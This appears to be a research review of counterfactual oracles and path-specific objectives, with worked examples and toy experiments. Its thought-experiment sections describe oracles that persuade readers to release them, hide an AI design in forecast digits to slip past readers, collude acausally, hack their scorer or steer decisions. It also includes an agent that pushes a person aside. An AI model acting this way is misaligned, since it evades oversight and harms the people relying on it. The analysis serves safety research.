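Predicting feedback from a model of the situation can avoid these enormous weights. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions. Suppose there are 100 recorded histories of ten random actions each. Probably none of them matches the default's actions at every step, as importance sampling requires. But the records contain about 500 uses of the default's action, which is plenty to estimate that action's effect. The data have to cover the states and actions that the default would reach, but they don't have to contain its whole sequence of actions.

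The saving depends on the state containing everything that affects what happens next. For a person, that would include opinions, memories and moods that no record shows in full. Jiang and Xie also note that accurate simulators of human psychology are hard to build. A model of people could therefore fit the recorded feedback well and still mispredict the feedback people would give after a month under a different policy.

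Designers could fill gaps in the data by asking experts what would have happened. Tang and Wiens, in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, show that even correct answers can cause errors if designers add them to the data as new records. In their example, two situations are equally common, and one is worth 1 point and the other 0 whatever anyone does, so the average is ½. If an expert answers only about the first situation, adding the answer as a new record makes that situation look twice as common as the other, and the estimate rises to ⅔. Tang and Wiens fix this by dividing each original record's weight between what happened and what the expert says would have happened.

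Their method can reduce both bias and noise, but wrong answers from the experts introduce a new bias. For counterfactual feedback, the choice of experts also matters, because if designers ask the agent's own users what they would have said, the agent can gain by influencing those users, an incentive the default was meant to remove.

Simulating the default also takes computation. Everitt and colleagues' Algorithm 5 restarts from the first state on every pass, so each decision requires more simulated steps as the agent's history gets longer. For example, an agent that has run for 1,000 steps might compare 100 policies, looking 50 steps ahead and making 1,000 passes for each policy. Simulating the policies' futures would take 5 million steps, and simulating the default from the beginning would take another 105 million. Faster approximations exist, and in a small simulation by Farquhar and colleagues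 they added less than 15% to training time.

### What no experiment can measure

More data and computation don't always help with the path-specific objective, whose score depends on a hybrid of the actual and default worlds. In the earlier example, where posts affect which accounts a user follows, write $F(a)$ for the accounts followed after action $a$, and $Z$ for the resulting opinions. The objective needs the clicks

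$$Y\big(a,\;F(a),\;Z(\bar a,F(\bar a))\big),$$

which include both $F(a)$ and $F(\bar a)$ for the same user.

Researchers often call a variable like $F$ a recanting witness (*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, 2026). The action affects $F$, which affects the outcome through both a path that counts and one that doesn't. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments are enough to determine a path-specific effect. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the result, this is possible if and only if there is no recanting witness, assuming a diagram with no hidden variables and independent background causes. Over several time steps, the robust state is usually a recanting witness, because it affects both the reward and the later delicate state.

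A small invented case shows how much can remain unknown. Half of all users follow a certain account, whichever feed they see. Their opinions always match that choice, and they click whenever the account and their opinions match. So everyone clicks under either feed. The click rate in the hybrid world depends on who follows the account:

| Who follows the account | Click rate in the hybrid world |
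|---|---|
| The same half of users under both feeds | 100% |
| One half under the calm feed, the other half under the provocative feed | 0% |
| A random half under each feed, independently | 50% |

Experiments that assign people to feeds, make them follow the account, or change their opinions directly give identical results in all three cases. Showing both feeds to one person doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the first feed may change how the person responds to the second.

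Researchers add assumptions to get a single answer. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists a standard set: every relevant value must have a nonzero probability, certain hidden common causes must be absent, and certain variables in the two worlds must be independent. In the invented case, assuming independence gives 50%. Another common assumption, monotonicity, gives 100% on the same data. Here, monotonicity means that the provocative feed never stops anyone from following the account.

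Without such assumptions, researchers can only calculate a range. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) analysed real data and found a wide range that included an effect of zero. A simulator produces a single number, but in the invented case its designers would have had to choose a row of the table when they wrote the simulator.

A wrong choice makes the score inaccurate, but it doesn't restore the incentive to manipulate as long as the delicate state used in the score doesn't depend on the agent's action. The agent may then optimise for people who would never have existed, but it gains nothing by changing real people.

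### Erasing answers only in the model

The oracle in Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* loses no real answers, because the blank screen exists only in its model of the world. The model is a prediction function $L$, fitted to a record of what happened when people read the answers.

By the earlier arithmetic, this saves 1,000 answers, but the record may not contain what $L$ needs to learn. Suppose the oracle has always published a sales forecast of 100, and sales have always been 130. Sales might be 130 even without a forecast, or they might be 70 without one, with the forecast adding 60. Both explanations fit the record, but they give different predictions for a blank screen. Varied forecasts would help to separate the explanations, although $L$ would still have to extrapolate from people who saw a number to people who saw none.

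With Holtman's substitute data, which come from unrelated questions, people lose no answers, but the data help only if those cases were otherwise similar to the present one. Collecting 1,000 real blank screens at a rate of 1% again takes 100,000 questions, and people lose 1,000 answers. But this oracle can also use the other 99,000 episodes to learn how the world works. If it therefore needs only 100 blank screens, people lose 100 answers instead of 1,000.

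## Thought experiments about influence that survives unread answers

The scoring-rule proof covers one oracle answering one question. In practice, an oracle would answer many questions, other oracles would answer similar ones, and people would read most of the answers. Researchers have used thought experiments, many of them in online discussions, to look for ways influence could return under these conditions.

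In some of these cases, an oracle gives misleading answers because other answers have shaped the world it predicts, although it gains nothing from this. In others, an answer that changes the world earns a higher score, so the oracle has a reason to manipulate people. One coherent example of either kind is enough to show a gap in the proof, but not to estimate how likely a trained system is to use it.

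### Asking again after an erasure

In the earlier flood example, the flood will trap 200 residents if nobody sees a forecast, and a published forecast of $o$ prompts $o$ people to leave. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 200, and if the forecast is published, all 200 leave.

After an erasure, however, the officials face a flood without a forecast, so they may well ask a backup oracle. Suppose each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure and there is no third one. The backup answers 200, because if its answer is also hidden, nobody will have seen any forecast. So in 99% of the cases where the main oracle's answer is hidden, people read the backup's answer and everyone leaves. The expected number of trapped residents after the main oracle's erasure is therefore

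$$0.99\times0+0.01\times200=2.$$

The main oracle answers 2. When people read that, two of them leave and the flood traps 198.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking again for this reason. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two erasures, the main oracle reports $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1)$, while the town needs $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1,E_2)$. The main oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone, because its hidden answer doesn't affect the flood, and 2 is an accurate forecast of what happens after an erasure. The sequence predictor that Armstrong proposed, which has no reward, would also learn to answer 2, since its record of floods after erasures would include the backup's effects.

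As backups are added, the main oracle's answer alternates between high and low. It is 200 with no backup, 2 with one, 196 with two and 6 with three, and it slowly approaches 100, the only forecast that stays accurate after publication. For some questions, backups don't change the answer. For example, if a project will succeed unless somebody forecasts failure, every oracle in the chain forecasts success.

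*Contest*, which offered \$1,000 in 2019 for good questions to ask an oracle, allowed only one run per episode. Entrants who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to justify doing so. Rubi and Johannes expect operators would find such a rule hard to follow, because operators want all their questions answered and would ask again in different words. If the same model answers the reworded question, it will probably repeat its hidden answer, and this time someone will read it. The proof's premise that a hidden answer has no effect then fails, and training on the outcome pushes the oracle towards fixed points.

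Answers to related questions can also reveal a hidden answer. A town that can't see how many people the flood will trap could estimate the number by asking how many rescue boats it will need. An erasure therefore has to cover the whole topic.

### Several oracles with separate draws

Rival companies can run into this problem even if each asks only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When one company's forecast is hidden, traders can still read the other's.

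Suppose a chip costs \$100 if traders see no forecast. If they see forecasts, it costs \$40 plus 0.8 times the average forecast they read. A single counterfactual oracle forecasts \$100, and publishing that forecast raises the price to \$120.

Now suppose there are two oracles, each with its own 1% chance of erasure, and both start by forecasting \$100. In its erased episodes, each sees an average price of $0.99\times120+0.01\times100=119.8$ dollars, so it raises its forecast to match. This raises the price in its rival's erased episodes to about \$135.50, and so on. The forecasts settle at the $x$ that solves

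$$x=0.99\,(40+0.8x)+0.01\times100,$$

which is about \$195. That is close to \$200, the only forecast that would stay accurate after publication. Neither oracle gained by pushing up the price, since the price in its erased episodes depended on its rival's forecast and not on its own. Chip buyers still pay almost twice as much as they would have without any forecasts.

The companies could fix this by sharing one random draw that hides both forecasts at once. If they train only on the episodes where the forecasts are hidden, both oracles learn to forecast \$100. A shared 1% draw hides all the forecasts in 1% of episodes, however many oracles take part. Separate 1% draws would take far too long to coincide, since two do so once in 10,000 episodes and ten do so once in $10^{20}$.

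But competitors would have to agree on the source of randomness and on which questions belong together, and they would all lose their forecasts at the same time. A shared draw also leaves out human analysts and ordinary forecasting software. Rubi and Johannes point out that the boundary between such systems and oracles is hard to define.

A similar loop can arise with only one oracle, if it predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. When people bring it an important question, it can infer that people in the imagined world would also want to ask an oracle and would build one, which would reason the same way. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracle would avoid fixed points altogether only if it imagined a world where oracles are impossible. A shared draw partly avoids the problem, because it produces real episodes in which all the participating oracles are silent.

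### Effects that outlast an episode

An erasure hides one answer, but people have already read most of the earlier ones. Suppose the sign in the earlier bridge example persuades 1% of the remaining drivers each month to switch permanently to the train. After two years, traffic on mornings when the sign is blank has fallen from 1,000 cars an hour to 786. A forecast of 786 is correct for those mornings, but without the sign there would still be 1,000 cars an hour.

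The proof still holds here, because today's hidden forecast has no effect on today's traffic. But the oracle's earlier answers can influence the forecast. Erasure works like a default policy that restarts in every episode, so the effects of those answers become part of the baseline.

Long forecasts are more vulnerable because people keep reading new answers while the judge waits for the outcome. Designers could prevent this by stopping all use of oracles on the topic until the judge has scored the hidden forecast. If a service made one 30-day forecast a day with a 1% chance of erasure, about 100 days of use would be followed by 30 days without forecasts, which is 23% of the time. With one-year forecasts, the share would be more than three-quarters. Erasing less often would reduce that share but also slow learning.

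### Reward from later episodes

In an online discussion of Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, one commenter objected that an oracle could answer every question with a message that persuades whoever reads it to release the oracle. Someone would eventually read the message, and the oracle would get the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic and the episode ends before that person reads anything. The commenter asked whether this simply assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward function, so they can make the reward episodic and train the oracle accordingly.

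This reply works for an oracle that maximises exactly the reward its designers specified. The objection still applies to a trained oracle that has acquired even a slight interest in later rewards. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes with a 1% chance of erasure, and a good answer scores 1 when erased, while K scores 0. Honest answers score an average of 0.01 per episode. If the oracle answers K in the first episode, it gives up that 0.01, but there is a 99% chance that someone reads K and releases the oracle, which can then collect 1 in each of the remaining 999 episodes. Answering K has the higher expected value if the oracle weights later rewards at more than about one hundred-thousandth of present ones.

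Rarer erasures make this worse, because they reduce the reward for honesty and make it more likely that someone reads K. So the proof that the erasure rate doesn't affect the best answer holds only if the oracle ignores later episodes.

Such an oracle might also try to influence which questions people ask. Rubi and Johannes note that one that maximises its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. If someone asks an oracle another question before the judge has scored an earlier, hidden forecast, the oracle could also try to use its new answer to make that forecast come true. Asking it nothing else until the judge has finished would prevent this.

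The discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* considers whether training would produce such an oracle. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes two ways training could instead lead to cross-episode influence. Population-based training, which keeps the models that perform best over many episodes, rewards it directly. Ordinary training might also produce it by accident, if models that ignore the artificial end of an episode are simpler or easier to find.

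Wei Dai, the post's author, replied that gradient descent should push against such models. Christiano adds that most common algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. This is reassuring about what the training procedure optimises, but a model may still generalise differently when it gets an opportunity that never came up in training.

To further protect against plans that span several answers, Bengio and colleagues make their predictor stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between questions. This would stop plans that depend on remembering earlier answers, but an oracle needs no memory to answer K every time.

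### When the judge's record is wrong

We saw earlier that an oracle might hack the machine that scores it. Christiano responds that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for this. A model that gives itself a perfect score stops being corrected, but so does one that interferes with its training in any other way. On this view, the problem is part of the wider question of what goals a model acquires in training. Still, if a model did hack the machine, training would no longer correct it.

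Other people or systems could also corrupt the judge. Dai describes a case in which a hostile government or AI gains control of the oracle's training signal. For example, suppose people ask which of several builders will finish a power station most cheaply, and the judge will look up the result on a website. If a dishonest builder is likely to take over the website and record itself as the winner, the oracle gets the best expected score by naming that builder, and people who read the forecast may then hire that builder. The oracle is predicting what the judge will record, which is no longer the same as what will happen, and it has no interest in who gets the contract.

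In a more speculative version, the oracle has a reason to help the attacker. A dangerous AI sometimes arises during an erased episode, takes over the judge, and gives a perfect score to any oracle whose hidden answer contained the AI's design. An oracle that expects this can raise its score by including the design in its answers. In episodes without erasure, people read the design and may build the AI.

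Suppose this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would raise the score from 0.9 to 1, for an expected gain of 0.0001. If hiding the design in the last digits of a long forecast lowers the oracle's score by only 0.00001, the oracle does better by including it. Rounding forecasts to a few digits would leave little room for such a message. The AI also needs a reason to cooperate. Nobody read the message in its own world, so it would be giving something up for a benefit that exists only in a world where the erasure didn't happen.

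Shorter episodes reduce the chance that such an AI arises in time, but overlapping forecasts can undo this. A one-month oracle might predict the answer of next month's oracle, which predicts the answer of the one after that. A message could then travel back ten years in 120 steps. The period of silence after an erasure would break this chain, because the next oracle would give no answer for the first one to predict. Even an unbroken chain could only speed up the arrival of an AI that was already going to exist.

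### A person who consults the oracle

According to *Results of \$1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best ideas for counterfactual oracles used them to speed up difficult human work. The oracle predicts what people would produce if they did the work themselves. After an erasure, people do the work without seeing the prediction, and an automatic system compares their result with it.

Hubinger's entry applied this to iterated amplification, a method of training an assistant to imitate a person who has the current assistant's help. After an erasure, a person answers the question $Q$ and may ask the oracle $M$ about subquestions. The oracle's loss is

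$$L=d\big(H(Q\mid M),\,M(Q)\big),$$

where $M(Q)$ is the hidden answer, $H(Q\mid M)$ is the person's answer with the oracle's help, and $d$ measures the difference between them. The same erasure procedure applies to each subquestion.

In this case the oracle's main answer is hidden, but the person reads most of its other answers while producing the result used to score the hidden one. Dai asked whether the oracle might choose those other answers to make the person easier to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle that answers each question only for that question's score has no reason to do so, and that an oracle with wider interests would be a problem anyway. Christiano won \$50 in the contest for this critique.

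Another objection is that a message could copy itself. Suppose the oracle answers every question with a convincing argument for repeating that argument word for word. The person reads it in reply to a subquestion and gives it as the answer to the main question, where it matches the hidden answer. If the oracle gives this message at every lower level, the message is also the best answer one level up, so treating each question separately doesn't rule it out.

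This loop can't start if the subquestions eventually become simple enough for people to answer without help. An honest prediction then gets the best score at the bottom level. People answering the questions one level up therefore get honest help, so honest predictions score best there too, and so on up to the top. Designers would therefore want the oracle to learn to answer the simplest questions first.

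Hubinger also suggested giving a reward only when every subquestion is erased too. Dai objected that people would then have to do all the work by hand. With ten subquestions per question and three levels below the main one, they would have to answer 1,111 questions, and each further level would multiply the total by about ten.

Hubinger next suggested subtracting from each loss the average loss on the other erased questions in the same tree. The losses then always add up to zero, so the answers can't all gain by cooperating. But as Hubinger acknowledged, the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so gradient descent makes the same updates with or without it. The change removes an incentive only for an ideal reward maximiser. For this reason, Christiano prefers to ask which models a training procedure would select, a question that most of the incentive arguments in these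 thought experiments don't settle.

### Cooperation without communication

In 2019, Armstrong described how two counterfactual oracles could cooperate even if they never exchange a message. Suppose oracles A and B each have a separate 1% chance of having their answer erased. Each can give either an honest forecast or a dangerous message containing a design for an AI that will give the other oracle a perfect score. If A's answer is erased and people read B's message, they may build the AI. The AI can then control events so that A gets its reward, without needing to release A.

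Suppose an honest forecast scores 0.8 on average and a dangerous message scores 0.5, unless the AI raises the score to 1. If people always build the AI after reading the message, A's expected scores in its erased episodes are:

| A's answer | B is honest | B gives the dangerous message |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0.800 | 0.998 |
| Dangerous message | 0.500 | 0.995 |

A scores higher with an honest forecast whatever B does. If each oracle treats the other's answer as fixed, both stay honest and score 0.8. But if they run the same program and A reasons that B will make the same choice it does, A compares 0.8 for honesty with 0.995 for the dangerous message, and both give the dangerous message. A's hidden answer has no causal effect on the outcome, but it is evidence about B's answer, which people do read. The expected outcome after an erasure therefore depends on A's answer, contrary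 to the proof's premise.

Making A consider only causal effects isn't enough if somebody else designed B. The AI in B's message could withhold A's reward unless A also gave the dangerous message. If B is certain to give that message, and A knows this, A gets a better score by giving it too.

In Armstrong's proposed remedy, A first works out what B would do if A, along with any copies or simulations of A, gave a fixed harmless default answer. B would gain nothing from the dangerous message in that case, so A predicts that B will be honest. A then picks the best answer to an honest B, which is an honest forecast.

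The method fails if B would give the dangerous message whatever A did, or if an earlier program built B to behave that way as a bargaining tactic. A would have to recognise the tactic and ignore it. A would also have to know which oracle it is. If A could design a successor, it would choose one that reasons differently.

A shared draw would remove the opportunity to trade, because people would never read one oracle's answer while the other's was hidden. But this would work only if each oracle were sure that no others exist with separate draws. An oracle that wasn't sure could still propose an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have made the same offer.

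Rubi and Johannes warn that this kind of reasoning could also undo the protection that an episodic reward provides, because an oracle might treat its answer as evidence about what its past and future copies do. They hope that training will produce oracles that consider only causal effects. But a capable oracle that also considers this evidence would give the same answers on the training examples, so no one could tell the two kinds apart from their training records.

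## Toy experiments with counterfactual scoring

Most of the arguments so far concern ideal agents that always find the best policy. Two early experiments instead trained small systems, one for each way of using a default policy. The 2017 experiment trained an oracle that forecasts company profits, and the 2020 experiment trained a gridworld agent that asks its parents for career advice. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but a reader can check nearly every number by hand, which makes it easy to see what they tested.

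### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company $i$ earns $26-i$, so profits run from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people do see it, investors and customers react. With $b$ for the erased profit (what the company earns when the forecast is hidden) and $o$ for the forecast, the profit after publication is

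$$F=0.7\,b+0.6\,o.$$

The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input is a list of 26 numbers, all zero except for a one that marks the company, and its output is a single forecast. The network learns only from erased episodes, though Armstrong and O'Rourke also measured its error in the episodes that people read.

For a company with an erased profit of 6, the network learns to forecast 6, because that is the outcome after every erasure. When people read this forecast, the company earns $0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8$, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A self-fulfilling forecast would satisfy $o=4.2+0.6\,o$, which gives 10.5.

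More training can't close the gap, because the network is trained to predict profit when nobody sees the forecast, and 6 is already the correct prediction. In the experiment, the mean squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in read ones. It could reach zero only because these profits have no random component. By the formula, each published forecast is too low by 30% of the erased profit, so the mean squared error in read episodes should settle at about 19 if every company comes up equally often. That is a typical error of 4.4, for companies that earn 12.5 on average when nobody sees a forecast.

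The error in read episodes falls during training even though the network never learns anything about readers, so someone who watched only that curve could be misled. If the network starts by forecasting zero for every company, its mean squared error is 212.5 in erased episodes but only about 104 in read ones, because publishing a forecast of zero lowers profits to 70% of their erased value. The error stays lower in read episodes until the forecasts pass half the erased profit.

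### What the read forecasts would have taught

Adding the read episodes to the training data would change the answer a great deal. Suppose people read 99% of forecasts and the network learns from every episode. A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 when people read it, so training raises the forecast towards 7.8. Publishing 7.8 leads to a profit of 8.88, so training raises the forecast again, until it settles at about 10.4. Without the 1% of erased episodes, it would settle at 10.5.

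A reader who knows the reaction rule can privately correct the counterfactual forecast by multiplying it by 1.3. But if the reader publishes the corrected figure of 7.8, the profit moves to 8.88 and the correction is wrong too. Armstrong suggests comparing the self-confirming forecast with the counterfactual one as a warning. The difference here is $10.5-6=4.5$, which is how far the self-confirming forecast would move the profit, while publishing the counterfactual forecast moves it by 1.8.

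Erasure has a clearer benefit if people ask which company will earn the most and the oracle publishes a forecast for that company alone. A company that earns 20 when the forecast is erased would earn 26 after a published forecast of 20, which is more than the 25 that the first company earns without a published forecast. The oracle could therefore make any of the top six companies the most profitable by picking it. An oracle scored only on erased episodes gets its best score by naming the first company, because that company earns the most when no forecast is published.

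The self-fulfilling forecasts are not harmful in this experiment. Compared with publishing no forecast, they would raise every company's profit by 75% (except the last company's, which is zero either way), while the counterfactual forecasts would raise it by 30%. The experiment also includes no answer that could persuade anyone to release the oracle, which was the danger that motivated the design. The network fits 26 fixed numbers by ordinary supervised learning, and it would have learned the same numbers if publication had been catastrophic. So the experiment illustrates the design's drawback, that a forecast is wrong once people read it, much better than it tests the design's protection.

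### Two parents on a small board

The 2020 experiment turns the earlier example of the child who asks a parent about a career into a gridworld. Armstrong and colleagues used a board four squares wide and three high:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Money | | |
| Father | Start | | Mother |
| | Stethoscope | | |

The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 every turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall, or has taken ten turns.

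An agent asks a parent by stepping onto that parent's square. The standard agent gives the two reward functions equal weight until it gets its first answer, which it then adopts as its reward function. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to take three steps east. The first two steps reach the mother and the third hits the wall, so the correct reward function is whatever the mother would say.

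Both agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every move, the agent shifts its estimate for that action and state towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for its next state. The shifts get smaller each time the agent repeats an action in the same state, and the exploration rate is 0.1. A state combines one of the twelve squares with one of three beliefs: banker, doctor or undecided. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results.

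The experiments compared the agents under four priors about what the parents would say. The "own score" is the score the standard agent expects under its own learning rule, and the "true score" uses the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best plan | Own score | True score | Counterfactual agent's best plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Take the money | 9.9 |
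| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Take the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | Ask the mother, do as she says | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 |

Under the first prior, both agents can predict that the mother would say "banker". The standard agent still has to hear her say it, because its learning rule counts only answers it has received. Going to her square and then to the money takes five turns instead of one. The detour lowers the score by 0.4 under either reward function, from 9.9 to 9.5 for a banker and from −0.1 to −0.5 for a doctor.

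When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent does not ask. While it is undecided, it values the money at half of 10 and expects 4.9 after the penalty for one turn. Asking the father would commit it to the stethoscope and leave it with 0.7. It therefore takes the money, which is worth nothing to a doctor, and ends up with −0.1.

The agent in the earlier Cake or Death example avoids asking for a similar reason. In a variant from *learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, the AI questions two guards, one honest and one a liar, and will adopt a guard's answer once it is 99% sure that guard is honest. It stops questioning them at 98%, because it expects the answer to commit it to the harder goal.

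Under the third prior, the standard agent goes to the father because he is closer. Asking him and fetching the right object takes three turns, for an average of $\tfrac12(9.7+0.7)=5.2$. His answer matches the mother's half the time. When it doesn't, the agent fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is $\tfrac12(5.2)+\tfrac12(-0.3)=2.45$. The counterfactual agent makes the five-turn trip to the mother and averages $\tfrac12(9.5+0.5)=5.0$.

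Both agents learned slowly under this prior, perhaps partly because the plans' scores differ so little. Taking the money without asking anyone scores 4.9, only 0.1 less than consulting the mother. If the penalty per turn were more than 0.125, the counterfactual agent would score higher by not asking.

If the parents always agree, the counterfactual agent can use the father's answer as evidence about the mother's, and the two agents behave identically.

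### Which parent is right

The counterfactual agent's apparently large advantage, the gap between 2.45 and 5.0, depends on which parent is assumed to be right. Armstrong and colleagues state that they take the default-based learning process as the correct one, which makes the mother's answer right by definition. Nothing on the board makes her better informed than the father.

Changing the default shows how much this matters. The table keeps the third prior, in which all four pairs of answers are equally likely, and scores three fixed plans by the reward function that each default would produce:

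| Plan | Default asks the mother | Default asks the father | Default asks nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the father, do as he says | 2.45 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Ask the mother, do as she says | 5.0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Take the money without asking | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

If the default is to ask the father, the standard agent's behaviour scores 5.2 instead of 2.45, and the plan that scored 5.0 scores 2.25. The counterfactual agent would then visit the father, as the standard agent does. If the default is to ask nobody, the correct reward function stays an even mix of the two careers, and the best plan is to go straight for the money. The standard agent behaves the same way in all three cases, so its score of 2.45 measures how far it departs from the designers' choice of parent.

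A standard agent that asks whoever is nearest ignores any good reason the designers may have to trust the mother. But the designers could tell the agent directly that only her answer counts. Under this prior, it would then walk to her and score 5.0 without any counterfactual.

The other results depend less on the choice of default. The wasted detour under the first prior lowers the score by 0.4 whichever career is correct. But if the default were to ask the father, the correct career would be "doctor", and the standard agent's trip to the mother and the money would score −0.5, while the counterfactual agent would score 0.9. When both parents would say "doctor", every default that consults a parent makes the stethoscope correct, so the refusal to ask is a real failure. Under a default that consults nobody, the same refusal would be the best available plan, with a true score of 4.9.

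These first two cases are also the ones where the counterfactual part of the design makes a difference. Restricting the standard agent to the mother's answers wouldn't stop it from walking over to hear an answer it could predict, or from avoiding an unfavorable one. The counterfactual agent acts on the predicted answer, so it has no reason to do either.

### What the agents did not have to learn

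In both cases, the agent's prior specifies with certainty what the mother would say. The agent learns how to move around the board through Q-learning, but its rule for updating beliefs is built in. An agent outside a toy world would need to learn a model of the person, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

The same board gives an idea of the risk. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that the mother would say "banker", and suppose the father's answer reveals nothing about hers. Going straight to the money has an expected score of $10q-0.1$, while asking her first has

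$$9.5\,q+0.5\,(1-q)=9q+0.5.$$

The agent skips the question whenever $q$ is above 0.6. By the same calculation, it goes to the stethoscope without asking only if it is more than 96% sure of "doctor". The counterfactual agent can't gain by changing the mother's answer, but it will act on a fairly weak guess if that guess favors the bigger reward. If its model wrongly puts "banker" at 70%, it goes to the money even if the mother would almost always have said "doctor".

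The experiments also leave out deception. The parents answer truthfully and no action changes what they say, so even the standard agent can manipulate its reward function only by choosing whom to ask or by not asking. It can't coach the mother, mislead her about the two careers or forge her reply. A table with 36 states and four actions also couldn't represent a plan to behave well only during training. The company oracle has roughly 3,600 adjustable numbers, far too few for results about it to carry over to a large language model without further evidence.

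The rewards on the board also depend only on objects. A commenter on *learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that can't influence which reward function it gets, but is rewarded for how often its human teacher smiles. The agent still gains by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling. In the gridworld, the equivalent would be a mother who says "make me happy" instead of naming a career. The counterfactual agent would accept that instruction without tampering with it, but could then carry it out by manipulating her.

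### Related tests since then

Nobody appears to have published an experimental test of either design in 2025 or 2026. Recent work by Heitzig on set-valued oracles and by Bengio and colleagues on a disinterested predictor consists of proofs and arguments.

The closest later experiment is Hudson's 2024 study of predictors whose forecasts influence a decision. A simulated manager chooses among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network sets the true probabilities of these outcomes, given the action and eight variables that describe the situation. The predictor forecasts the outcome of each action, and the manager tends to choose the actions whose forecasts look best.

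Training adjusts the predictor by following a gradient, which measures how small changes to the model would affect its error. Hudson included the forecasts' effect on the manager's choice in this gradient, which is how the individually trained models mentioned earlier learned to manipulate that choice. Their accuracy improved more on the chosen actions than under any other method, but across all actions it rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the manager's results stopped improving.

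Hudson then tried to train predictors that had already learned to steer to stop doing so. One method removed the manager's choice from the gradient, so that training treated each outcome as if the forecast could not have affected it. This reduced steering about as well as making a predictor compete against an identical copy of itself. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and gave the manager better results. Hudson guesses that the differing forecasts led the manager to try a wider range of actions.

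Removing the manager's choice from the gradient has the same purpose as erasure, since the predictor no longer gets credit for influencing the outcome. But the manager still reads every forecast, so the training data include only the outcomes of actions chosen after reading one. Erased episodes would add outcomes of actions the manager chooses without a forecast.

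## Simulations with influenceable users and corruptible feedback

In the toy experiments, the agent could not change what a person wanted or said, but later simulations allow this. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a path-specific objective that ignores any effect that passes through a delicate state. They tested it on an agent that can push a person out of its way and on a recommender whose users come to like whatever they see. Another DeepMind team trained agents that could tamper with the device that delivered their feedback.

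### The person on the path

An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The short way is quick, but a person is standing on it. The agent can take the long way, try the short way or push the person into the river:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
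| Push | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short way. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as a delicate state and uses a fixed baseline, so it scores each plan as if the person will stay where they are now. While the person is on the path, pushing them and taking the short way scores 0, because the scoring treats the short way as still blocked. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

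If the person has already fallen into the river, they are in the river under the baseline too, so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. They also calculate a corrected score that subtracts 11 for each push, but they did not train an agent on this score.

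| Agent | Ordinary reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, sometimes random | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the last agent pushes the person in about 5% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues think it sensible for the agent to take the open path after a push, since the harm is already done. If it took the long way after each accident instead, its corrected score would be only about 0.5.

 

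But the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid such accidents. A change the agent has made becomes part of the baseline for its next decision, as with the social media feed whose default restarts every week. If the baseline were the person's original position, the agent would take the long route even when the short one was open.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for pushing would also solve this problem. They use the example to show how the objective works, and intend the objective for states where nobody knows what penalty to write.

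### Users who like what they see

Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment uses the news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. A small neural network picks an article for each visitor. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the visitor clicks with a probability equal to their interest in the article, and a click makes that user type more loyal.

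Users also become more interested in any type of article they are shown, whether or not they click. If $W_{x,a}$ is the interest of user type $x$ in article type $a$, each recommendation changes it by

$$W_{x,a}\leftarrow W_{x,a}+0.003.$$

The simulation then rescales that user type's interests to make their squares add up to 1, so a growing interest in one topic reduces the others. Krueger and colleagues based this rule on evidence that people find a news story more believable if they have seen it before.

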